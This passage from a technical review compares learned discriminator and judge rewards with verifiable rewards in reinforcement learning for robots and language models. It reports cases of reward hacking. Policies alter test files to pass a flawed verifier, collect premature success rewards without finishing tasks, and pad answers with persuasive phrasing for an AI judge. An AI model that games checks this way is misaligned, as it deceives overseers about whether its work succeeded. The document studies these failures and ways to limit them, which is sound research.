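$$\hat{r} \approx k r + b, \qquad k > 0$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\hat{r}$ the prediction. With $k = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, true rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.15 and 0.45. Both predictions are wrong, but if every episode has the same length, the best policy is unchanged. A policy's mistakes, by contrast, build up, since one wrong movement leads to an unfamiliar position where another mistake is more likely.

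### Vision-language-action policies

Most recent robotics work starts from a *vision-language-action* (VLA) model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers first train it on demonstrations, so reinforcement learning improves skills the model already has, much as it does for a chatbot.

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a VLA model in simulation with PPO. They compared the environment reward with several learned rewards based on Qwen3-VL, an open model that handles images and text. One learned reward estimated how much of the task was complete, from 0 to 1, and another classified the task as finished or unfinished.

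*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) used a real robot arm and a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The true reward was a person's verdict at the end of each attempt. The learned reward was a score from 1 to 5 from a model that watched a video of the whole attempt. Few robot datasets contain failures, so the researchers created failure examples by pairing videos of success with different instructions or cutting the videos short. They also tested scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics.

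Zhu and Wang used TAD (trajectory-only adversarial distillation), whose reference examples come from a better "teacher" policy. The table gives success rates for all three studies. Its last column is the improvement from the learned reward divided by the improvement from the true reward.

| Study | Task | Learned reward | Before | True reward | Learned reward result | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
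| Wu and colleagues | Simulated manipulation | Progress score | 55.6% | 60.7% | 58.9% | 65% |
| Wu and colleagues | Simulated manipulation | Completion verdict | 55.6% | 60.7% | 57.0% | 27% |
| Lee and colleagues | Move a toy monkey | RoboReward | 5% | 75% | 50% | 64% |
| Lee and colleagues | Move a toy monkey | Gemini | 5% | 75% | 10% | 7% |
| Lee and colleagues | Open a drawer | RoboReward | 10% | 90% | 80% | 88% |
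| Lee and colleagues | Open a drawer | Gemini | 10% | 90% | 45% | 44% |
| Zhu and Wang | Put an object on a plate (simulated) | TAD's discriminator | 26.2% | 93.8% (teacher) | 76.6% | 75% |

The best learned reward in each study produced about two-thirds to nine-tenths of the improvement that the true reward did, but these shares are imprecise. Lee and colleagues ran 20 trials per result, so the difference between 80% and 90% on the drawer task is only two trials. In Wu and colleagues' simulated experiment, even the environment reward added only five points, and each figure comes from one trained policy.

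A learned reward can also be worse than no further training. When Wu and colleagues trained with RoboReward, the success rate fell from 55.6% to 53.4%. They used it to score every ten steps during an attempt, but Lee and colleagues had designed it to score attempts at the end, which may explain the difference. Rewarding progress as estimated by an unmodified Qwen3-VL also lowered the success rate, to 54.4%.

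Both studies suggest that progress is a better target for a learned reward than success alone. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found that learned progress scores worked nearly as well as a true yes-or-no reward, while a learned yes-or-no reward did much worse. One likely reason is that an incorrect progress score is often only slightly off, while an incorrect yes-or-no score reverses the reward.

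Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This result looks more encouraging than the mathematics experiment, where fine-tuning a verifier raised its accuracy but made it easier to exploit. But the correlation comes from versions of one model on three simulated tasks, so it may not hold between models with different weaknesses.

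### What the teacher contributed to TAD

The 93.8% in the table belongs to TAD's teacher, a policy with the same architecture that had already been trained with GRPO, so it is not a matched comparison. TAD depended on that earlier round of reinforcement learning, presumably on the simulator's reward, to produce a successful policy to imitate.

Zhu and Wang also compared TAD with a method that reads the probabilities the teacher assigns to the policy's actions. That method reached 81.6% after about 15,000 practice attempts, while TAD took about 77,000 to reach 76.6%. TAD is therefore mainly useful when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, as with a proprietary robot system.

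One of Zhu and Wang's early runs used random noise as the reward, and success during training still peaked at 42%. They did not run their standard evaluation on that policy, so the figure is not comparable with those in the table, but it shows that a temporary rise in training success is weak evidence that a discriminator is working.

### Learned labels for supervised training

VLAW (Guo et al., February 2026), which uses a judge to select training examples, did better than fine-tuning on real successes alone. Both methods used success labels from the real trials, and VLAW's judge labelled only the extra attempts from its learned video simulator, so the result does not show that learned labels are better than true ones. The extra examples helped most with drawing a circle, where success was 78% with them and 56% without. For stacking blocks, the figures were 92% and 88%.

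A learned simulator adds errors that no judge can correct, because even a perfect judge would accept a video that wrongly shows a success. When Guo and colleagues trained their simulator only on expert demonstrations, it showed 11 of 20 failed interactions as successes. After further training on the robot's own attempts, including failures, this happened in only 1 of 20 cases.

*VLA-RFT* (2025) also trains a policy inside a learned simulator, but with GRPO. It beat supervised fine-tuning after 400 steps and needed far less interaction than methods that use a conventional simulator. The comparison with those methods changes both the simulator and the reward, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

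Supervised training does not make a poor scorer safe. Wu and colleagues used progress scores to select and weight real-robot attempts for imitation, with 60 test trials per result:

| Task | Before | Unmodified Qwen3-VL | Fine-tuned progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
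| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The unmodified model gave the best result on the tissue box task but did serious damage on the drawer task, which testing on the tissue box alone would not have revealed.

### High scores without success

In some experiments, the learned reward rose while the robot made no real progress. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a general-purpose vision-language model to score a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task. The model often signaled success too early, and the policy learned to collect these mistaken rewards and never completed the task.

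*Dream2Reward* (2026) found a similar problem with *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a model that scores progress from several camera views. *Dream2Reward* trained policies from scratch in simulation to close a drawer and a microwave, and many of those trained on Robo-Dopamine's scores earned more reward without getting closer to finishing. But *Robo-Dopamine* reports that the same kind of reward raised a real robot's success rate from almost zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, after the reward model had adapted to the task using one demonstration. The two papers used different tasks and training methods, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence of how the reward will perform in the other.

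*SOLE-R1* (2026) separates two kinds of policy failure by comparing the learned score with true success. If the score is high and success is low, the policy is hacking the reward. If both are low, the scorer detects failure but gives too little guidance for the policy to improve. Policies scored by general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed in the first way, while those scored by SOLE-R1's own video model more often failed in the second. All the models sometimes gave moderate scores to unfinished tasks when objects were close to the right place or lined up with it.

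The results also depend on how true success is measured. TAD's main result counts an attempt as a success if the object was on the plate at any point. Before training, 78% of those attempts still counted as successes at the end. That share was 68% after 150 training steps and 77% in the best run, so the policy became much better at reaching the goal but no better at keeping the object there. The discriminator's lack of information about the object's position can't fully explain this, because the share was only 73% for the method that used the teacher's probabilities and no discriminator.

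## How do learned and verifiable rewards compare in language models?

In mathematics and coding, researchers can test how well a discriminator replaces the true reward by withholding an answer check from training and using it only to score the trained policy. In some studies the learned reward matched the verifiable one, and in others it barely improved the policy.

### Training with the answer check withheld

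Bou and colleagues call their method Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). Its only reward, apart from a format check, is a co-trained judge's probability that an answer is a reference. They tested RAL on three tasks that a program can check:

- **Multiplication:** multiply two four-digit numbers.
- **Countdown-Code:** write a Python expression that uses three or four given numbers once each to reach a target.
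- **SMILES-to-formula:** convert SMILES, a text code for a molecule's structure, into a chemical formula. For example, CCO stands for ethanol, whose formula is C2H6O. The code omits the hydrogen atoms, so the policy has to work out how many there are.

All the policies and judges were Qwen3 models. The table gives scores on 800 held-out questions, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES-to-formula |
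|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
| Verifiable reward | 0.938 ± 0.017 | 0.858 ± 0.024 | 0.679 ± 0.033 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 0.861 ± 0.024 | 0.718 ± 0.031 | 0.773 ± 0.029 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 ± 0.016 (4B) | 0.878 ± 0.023 (32B) | 0.816 ± 0.027 (32B) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 ± 0.008 | 0.449 ± 0.034 | 0.945 ± 0.016 |

With the larger judge, RAL matched the verifiable reward on the first two tasks, where the small differences could be due to chance, and scored 13.7 points higher on SMILES-to-formula. The intervals are about as wide as you would expect from sampling 800 questions alone, so they don't seem to include variation between training runs.

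Supervised fine-tuning trained the policy to give the reference answers without reasoning. This failed completely at multiplication, where a small model needs to work through the steps, but it beat every other method on SMILES-to-formula, the task where RAL had its largest win over the verifiable reward.

Two choices favoured RAL. Bou and colleagues trained it for longer than the baselines because it has to learn its reward as well as the task, and they reported each run's best checkpoint on the held-out questions. They did the same for the baselines, but a designer who can't check answers couldn't identify the best checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint this way matters most on Countdown-Code, where runs with smaller judges stopped improving or got worse.

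Extra training doesn't fully explain the SMILES result, because RAL also improved faster than the verifiable reward on that task. On the other tasks, RAL needed the extra training to match or pass the verifiable reward. In multiplication, the 1.7B and 4B judges were slightly behind the verifiable reward after 2,000 steps and caught up by step 3,000. On Countdown-Code, the 32B judge had moved ahead by step 4,000.

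Bou and colleagues changed the judge's size while keeping the policy and training settings fixed, so the benefit of a larger judge is fairly clear. But training with a large judge takes a lot of compute. The 32B judge on Countdown-Code was about 19 times the size of the policy it trained, though it isn't needed after training.

### Partial credit for wrong answers

Bou and colleagues suggest that a learned reward could beat an exact answer check because it helps when every answer in a group is wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group if all the rewards are 0. For a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

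Suppose the policy gives four wrong formulas for ethanol, and the judge scores them as follows:

| Answer | Answer check | Advantage | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2H5O | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | +1.63 |
| C2H4O | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C3H9O | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.82 |
| CHO2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.82 |

The judge's scores are invented, but they show how training can favour the formula that is only one hydrogen atom short.

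Three observations support this explanation. Many more groups had nonzero advantages under RAL than under the verifiable reward. The SMILES policy started with the lowest accuracy of the three, so it would have produced the most groups with no correct answer. On Countdown-Code, training with RAL produced answers numerically closer to the target than training with the answer check did.

As with success classifiers in robotics, this help depends on the discriminator being imperfect, since a perfect one would give all four formulas 0.

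A program can also give partial credit, for example by counting how many atoms a formula is off by. Bou and colleagues computed this count but used it only for evaluation. The SMILES result therefore shows that a graded learned reward can beat a yes-or-no check, but it doesn't show whether one would beat a graded check.

### Learned rewards that fell short

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) also used only expert answers to train policies to reason. Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), starts from the supervised training goal of making the expert's answers likely. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which is impractical to compute.

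RARO instead looks for a reward $r$ whose best policy, under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, makes the expert's answers likely. The gradient for the reward's parameters $\phi$ is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla_\phi r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\nabla_\phi r]\Big)$$

Each update raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the policy's own.

Cai and colleagues first tried a critic that classified one answer at a time. Training was unstable because the critic's accuracy fell to chance once the policy came close to the expert. Their final critic compares an expert answer with a policy answer to the same question, and either labels one as the expert's or labels the pair a tie. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic labels the policy's answer as the expert's, and a fixed reward for a tie.

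The critic is also trained with reinforcement learning. It earns 1 for picking the expert and a smaller reward, $\tau$, for declaring a tie. If its best guess has probability $q$ of being right, guessing earns $q$ on average, so a tie is better whenever $q < \tau$. With $\tau = 0.6$, the critic should declare a tie unless it is at least 60% sure. When two answers are equally good, the policy then gets a steady reward instead of randomly getting 0 or 1.

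RARO beat the best other verifier-free method by 13.7 points on a Countdown puzzle, 8.2 points on general mathematics, and 19.1 points on poetry writing, where GPT-5 compared the policy's poems with expert ones. On Countdown, RARO nearly matched training on the verifiable reward. Bou and colleagues note that RARO's reported accuracy is lower than that of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

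*Right in the Right Way* reports weaker results for policies trained on the discriminator's score alone, without the verifier that its main method also uses. As described earlier, the bug-fixing policy learned only to make small edits. On Countdown-Code, the policy rarely cheated, but its accuracy barely improved. Adding the verifier raised accuracy from 20% to 60%. In story writing, the policy's win rate against human stories rose only slightly.

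### Possible reasons for the conflict

All three studies used a version of Countdown, so their differences are easiest to see there.

| | RAL | RARO | *Right in the Right Way*, discriminator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B |
| Discriminator | Separate model, 1.7B to 32B | Same model as the policy | Separate copy of the policy's model |
| What it receives | One expression and a note on whether the test file changed | An expert answer and a policy answer | Both submitted files |
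| Does it reason first? | No | Yes | No |
| References | Valid solutions from GPT-5.5 | Expert answers | Solutions from o4-mini, 10% of which cheat |
| Result | Matches the verifiable reward with a 32B judge | Nearly matches it | Little improvement |

RAL's comparisons show that the judge's size matters, but RARO came close to the verifiable reward's performance with a critic of only 1.5 billion parameters. That critic could write out the arithmetic before giving its verdict, while RAL's judges had to answer immediately. Written reasoning may partly make up for a smaller model, though none of the three studies tested this directly.

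RAL matched the verifiable reward only after thousands of training steps, so a shorter experiment would have found a gap. But more training alone isn't enough, since RAL's smaller judges stopped improving on Countdown-Code.

**What the discriminator receives.** RAL's judge had a simpler input than the discriminator that received both files, and the judge's prompt listed the rules for a valid solution. The rules probably helped, but they don't seem essential, because RAL also worked well on SMILES-to-formula, where the prompt gave the task without saying that reference answers were correct.

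Changing the training labels can also make a discriminator rely less on style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) does this with R-AIRL, which scores the reasoning as well as the answer. The method's positive examples include policy reasoning that reaches the expert's final answer, and its negative examples include expert reasoning with errors added, so writing style alone can't separate the two sets.

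R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, with the best of three scoring schemes chosen for each. More detailed scoring was often worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with one score at the end of the reasoning and 38.4% with a score for every token. Supervised fine-tuning reached 70.1%. R-AIRL compares final answers with the expert's, which is a simple answer check, so it uses information about correctness that RAL does not have.

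Correctness is easier to judge from the answer in some tasks than in others. Evaluating an arithmetic expression is easy, but checking a bug fix requires predicting how the program will behave. The size of the edit is much easier to see than whether it works.

This could explain the bug-fixing result in *Right in the Right Way*, but not the poor result on Countdown-Code, where solutions are easy to check. A more likely cause there is that the discriminator was small and couldn't reason before judging, perhaps together with the cheating demonstrations. For bug fixing, training the same policy with a much larger judge would show whether the problem is the task or the discriminator.

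### How good does a grader have to be?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how well language models can replace unit tests. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In two runs, a frozen judge read each program Qwen wrote, without running it, and predicted which tests it would pass. The table gives the average reward from the real tests on 90 held-out problems.

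| Source of training reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3 4B judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3 30B judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Unit tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

Training with the 30B judge produced 96% of the improvement in final score that training with unit tests did, and training with the 4B judge produced 42%. With the 4B judge, the policy peaked early and then got worse while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but the 4B judge's "pass" verdicts were wrong more often. Each judge was used in only one run, and each graded a different policy's programs, so the comparison can't show which kind of error caused the decline.

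Plesner and colleagues also added artificial errors to the real test results. For each prompt, with probability $p$, they reversed every test result for the 16 programs written for it. Each score below is an average of two evaluations late in training, over three to six runs per setting.

| Share of groups reversed | Score | Average advantage, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | 100% |
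| 10% | 0.884 | 80% |
| 20% | 0.884 | 60% |
| 30% | 0.870 | 40% |
| 40% | 0.806 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.355 | 0% |

Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage. On average, the advantages are therefore $(1-p) - p = 1-2p$ times their original size. The policy still moves in the right direction when $p$ is below one half, only more slowly. (The last column ignores a penalty for answers with no code block, which the errors never affected.)

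The policy tolerated error rates of up to 30% fairly well, but performance dropped sharply at 40%. Even at 20%, the confidence interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. At 50%, results varied greatly between runs.

Errors seem to do more damage when they affect programs separately than when they affect whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 when errors reversed whole groups, 0.864 when they reversed individual programs and 0.854 when they reversed individual test results. The last two scores are averages of only two runs each. Separate errors can rank a bad program above a good one from the same group.

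These errors were random and changed each time a prompt came up, so the policy couldn't learn to exploit them. A real judge may make consistent errors that the policy can exploit, so a 30% error rate isn't a safe limit for it.

### Choosing a grader by accuracy

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) studied real graders on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model decided which criteria an answer met, and the policy's reward was the weighted total. No program can check such answers, so the researchers used three frontier models as the reference: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

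They screened 52 graders and chose 12 for training. The table shows some results on hard questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. *F1* measures a grader's agreement with the reference models. It is high when the grader finds most of the criteria an answer meets and rarely accepts criteria the answer doesn't meet.

| Grader | F1 | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
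| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A very weak grader can harm training. LFM2 24B was barely better than chance as a grader, since its accuracy, precision and recall imply a Youden's $J$ of about 0.08. The 8B policy trained with it still improved, but the two smaller policies ended up worse than before training. The 1.7B policy's average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

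Policies trained with Qwen3 8B as the grader collapsed, while those trained with Gemma 4 26B were among the best. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the two graders had the same F1 and nearly the same $J$ (roughly 0.55 for Qwen3 8B and 0.58 for Gemma). If the errors had been random, graders with such similar error rates should have produced similar policies. The researchers did not find the cause of the collapse.

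The point at which a grader becomes harmful also depends on the policy and the test. On a broader HealthBench set that included easier questions, the 1.7B policy scored 0.29 before training, and only three of the 11 graders used to train it raised that score.

Gemma 4 26B was a good, inexpensive grader. It cost about $0.45 per 1,000 answers, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Across all three subjects, the 8B policies trained with Gemma as the grader scored an average of one point below the best policy in each comparison. However, Plesner and colleagues picked it after seeing the results. They never trained a policy with any of the reference models, so the value of more expensive grading is unknown. They also did not repeat runs with controlled random seeds.

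Some of the measured improvement may come from longer answers. With every grader, answers to the legal and financial questions grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just below the 5,000-token limit. The extra text might have added useful detail, or it might have satisfied more criteria without improving the advice.

### Tasks with no true reward

Adversarial training can also copy another model's style and abilities without access to its internal probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD), in which a discriminator learns to tell a student model's responses from a teacher's. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student performed comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a chatbot evaluation scored by another language model. GAD also beat ordinary supervised training on the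 teacher's responses.

According to *SODA* (2026), GAD needs a warm-up in which the student trains on the teacher's responses and the discriminator trains on pairs of responses. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) states that the reward also depends on which student responses the discriminator trains against. Its method keeps some comparisons in use for longer to make the reward more stable.

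Bou and colleagues' study of grant abstracts is a harder test because its references are real documents by many scientists. They trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 titles, with a 235-billion-parameter judge. Evaluators then saw a title with a real and a generated abstract and tried to pick the generated one. The table shows how often they chose wrongly, so a perfect imitation would score 50%.

| Source of abstract | Five language models (average) | Human experts |
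|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | At most 4% | 44% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |
| RAL | 35% | 55% |

The experts, who all held or were studying for a biomedical PhD, did no better than guessing on RAL's abstracts. The evidence that training helped fool them is weaker, because the starting model already fooled them 44% of the time and RAL's figure has a margin of error of nine points. The improvement is much clearer in the language models' results.

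Supervised fine-tuning is the fairest comparison because it used the same real abstracts. It fooled the language models only 4% of the time. The frontier models were not fine-tuned on the grant abstracts. Their low scores show that their writing was easier to recognise, but not necessarily that their proposals were worse.

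## When is it better to combine the learned signal with the true reward?

For many tasks, the true reward measures only part of what the designer wants. Unit tests show whether a program works but not whether a colleague could read it. Other true rewards contain errors or are impractical to compute for every answer. A discriminator can help with some of these problems, but how well it does so depends on how the training code combines the two signals.

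### Adding and multiplying

The simplest combinations are a weighted sum and a product. Suppose an answer check gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, while a discriminator gives 0.9 to a wrong answer that looks human and 0.1 to a correct answer that looks odd.

| Combined reward | Wrong but human-like | Correct but odd |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Sum, with 0.4 on the check and 0.6 on the discriminator | 0.54 | 0.46 |
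| Product | 0 | 0.10 |

Under the product, a wrong answer always earns 0, so it can never outscore a correct one. Under a sum, whether it can depends on the weights. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) point out in *G3PO* that when the learned score lies between 0 and 1, the check's weight must be above 0.5 to guarantee that a sum ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If the learned score has no limits, as with most preference reward models, no weight can guarantee this.

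Standardising each signal within the group before adding them also removes the guarantee that correct answers score higher than wrong ones. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and the discriminator gives one correct answer 0.55 and the other seven answers 0.60. After standardisation, that correct answer's total is 1 − 2.65 = −1.65, while each wrong answer's total is −1 + 0.38 = −0.62, so a difference of 0.05 in the learned score outweighs correctness.

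The product's guarantee applies to single answers, not to policies. Suppose rewriting a faulty program works 60% of the time and gets a discriminator score of 0.1, while a small edit works 30% of the time and scores 0.3. The product averages 0.06 for rewriting and 0.09 for editing, so it favours the less reliable method. An unweighted sum averages 0.7 for rewriting and 0.6 for editing, so it favours rewriting.

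### Training on the product

*Right in the Right Way* calls its product method VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning). Let $v$ be 1 if the verifier accepts an answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward for a prompt then splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}[v \cdot D] = \Pr(v=1)\cdot \mathbb{E}[D \mid v=1]$$

The first factor is the pass rate. The second is the average discriminator score of the accepted answers, which measures how closely they resemble the demonstrations through the Vincze–Le Cam divergence described earlier. The paper writes the second factor as an average over all the policy's answers, but in general the equation holds only for an average over the accepted answers.

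Rejected answers earn 0 whatever the discriminator's output, so VARL trains the discriminator only on accepted answers and demonstrations. Including rejected answers could distort the reward. Suppose half the demonstrations are long, half the policy's correct answers are long, and 90% of its wrong answers are long. If the policy is right 20% of the time, 82% of its answers are long. A discriminator that judged only by length and trained on the demonstrations and all the policy's answers would give long answers 0.38 and short ones 0.74. This would push the policy to shorten its correct answers, although their lengths already match the demonstrations. If the discriminator trained on only the correct answers and the demonstrations, it would give both lengths 0.5.

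The researchers tested VARL on three tasks.

**Bug fixing.** A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was instructed to correct faulty Python programs without rewriting them. The data were 22,000 such programs from programming competitions, each with unit tests and a human fix. VARL raised accuracy on 500 held-out programs from 50% to 65%, and the sizes of the model's edits closely matched those of human fixes. Training on the unit tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite the instruction.

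**Story writing.** The demonstrations were 25,000 popular Reddit stories. In place of a verifier, a language-model judge compared each generated story with a human one, so this experiment combined two learned rewards. A different, stronger judge scored the trained policies on 200 prompts. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the first judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of that policy's stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories.

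In Countdown-Code, the policy had to solve a number puzzle and return its solution with the test file unchanged. The verifier used for the training reward was flawed because it ran the solution against whatever test file the policy returned, so the policy could pass by altering the tests. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly matching the accuracy from training with the correct test file. Cheating rose near step 30 and then fell almost to zero, probably because cheating answers passed the flawed verifier and were then used as negative examples for the discriminator.

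With VARL, the policy's final cheating rate was about 1%. Without the discriminator, it cheated in more than 96% of its answers, even with a KL penalty. VARL's rate was also well below the 10% found in this task's demonstrations, possibly because the policy's altered files looked different from those in the demonstrations.

Adding the verifier's output and the discriminator's score made little difference in bug fixing but did much worse than multiplying them on Countdown-Code, because a sum can reward cheating more than honest work. Suppose the discriminator gives 0.05 to an altered test file and 0.8 to any honest attempt, and the policy solves 20% of the puzzles honestly. Under the sum, the reward is 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 for cheating and averages 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.00 for an honest attempt, so the sum favors honest work only once the policy solves more than a quarter of the puzzles. Under the product,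 the reward is 0.05 for cheating and averages 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for an honest attempt.

The product therefore suits tasks that the policy can already solve fairly often and that have good demonstrations. Like an answer check alone, it gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every answer in a group fails.

### Adding scores for reasoning steps

Adding the learned signal to the true reward can still distinguish between answers when they all fail the true reward's check. For mathematics problems, *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* cuts the policy's reasoning into slices of roughly 320 tokens, and a discriminator marks each slice as sound (1) or unsound (0). The reward is the exact answer check plus the average mark, with equal weights. A wrong answer can therefore at most tie with a correct one, which happens when the discriminator marks every slice of the wrong answer sound and every slice of the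 correct answer unsound.

The discriminator trains alongside the policy and earns reward for distinguishing the policy's reasoning slices from reference reasoning, and for making judgments that agree with whether the final answer was correct. The second reward ties its judgments to correctness, but imperfectly, because sound steps sometimes precede a wrong answer.

On AIME 2024, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 54.0% to 61.3% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 43.7% to 53.7%. These gains include the effect of ordinary training on the answer check. For the Qwen model, the researchers separated the contributions:

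| Training reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Answer check | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Answer check + fixed, untuned critic | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| Answer check + fixed discriminator, tuned to judge slices | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| Answer check + co-trained discriminator | 61.3% | 44.3% |

On AIME 2024, the answer check alone accounts for 2.3 points of the 7.3-point gain, the fixed discriminator adds 2.3 and co-training adds 2.7. The discriminator and co-training together add five points, or about one and a half problems on a 30-problem test, though the scores average 30 attempts at each problem. Training took 19 hours instead of 16, and the researchers kept the increase that small by limiting each of the discriminator's responses to 128 tokens. Without that limit, training took 43 hours and the results were no better.

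### Ranking by correctness first

G3PO, a method from Pronesti and colleagues, combines the two signals without requiring a choice of weights. It ranks the answers in a group by correctness and uses the learned score only to order answers with the same verdict. It then spaces the advantages evenly from +2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. In a group of six with three correct answers, a wrong answer with the highest learned score still ranks below every correct answer and gets −0.4.

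They compared this with other combinations of an answer check and a process reward model, using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 37.4% |
| Process score only | 36.4% |
| Sum, with 0.2 on the check | 36.0% |
| Sum, with 0.5 on the check | 37.5% |
| Sum, with 0.8 on the check | 39.5% |
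| Sum of separately standardised signals | 37.6% |
| Correctness first (G3PO) | 42.1% |

Adding the learned signal and the answer check with equal weight barely improved on the check alone, while giving the check more weight did better. Ranking alone doesn't explain G3PO's lead, since ranking by either signal on its own gave at most 37.1%. However, each result comes from a single training run.

Putting correctness first limits reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. When Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long, the average process score under the equal sum rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Under G3PO, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy fell by 0.5 points. If every answer in a group is wrong, the learned score alone determines the ranking, and the top-rated wrong answer gets the full advantage of +2.

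VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, trains on the answer check whenever a group contains both correct and wrong answers, and uses a process reward model only when every answer in the group is wrong. This fallback matters on hard problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced no correct answer for 83% of the prompts in one difficult dataset, and one pass of ordinary GRPO training reduced this only to 78%. VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its score and the scores of all later steps, which can favour answers with more steps if the scores are positive.

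All these methods assume the check is right. If the check rejected a correct answer with a learned score of 0.9 and accepted a wrong one with a score of 0.1, the product and G3PO would both favour the wrong one. The sum with a weight of 0.4 on the check would favour the correct one, by 0.54 to 0.46. The same weighting did harm in the first example, where the check was right and the discriminator was wrong. A designer should therefore give more weight to whichever signal makes fewer errors on the policy's own answers.

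### True answers for a few prompts

Sometimes the true answer is available for only a small share of the prompts. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how small that share can be. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with the model itself as the judge. The reward was the log-probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from an answer check.

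With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and describe it as the only logical conclusion. Averaging the scores of four different judges smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse.

Rentschler and Roberts then put the true answer into the judge's prompt for some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the problems included true answers and declined only slightly when 1% did. They suggest that the known answers keep the judge's standard of correctness from drifting.

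Using the logarithm of the judge's probability as the reward may also have helped. Suppose a persuasive phrase raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on ordinary prompts, but a wrong answer gets only 0.00001 when the judge has the true answer. With the logarithm, the phrase gains 0.095 on ordinary prompts and loses 11.4 on the others. If 1% of prompts include the true answer, the phrase lowers the average reward by 0.02. If the reward were the probability itself, the phrase would raise the average by 0.08. A bounded reward might therefore need true answers on more prompts, although Rentschler and Roberts did not test this.

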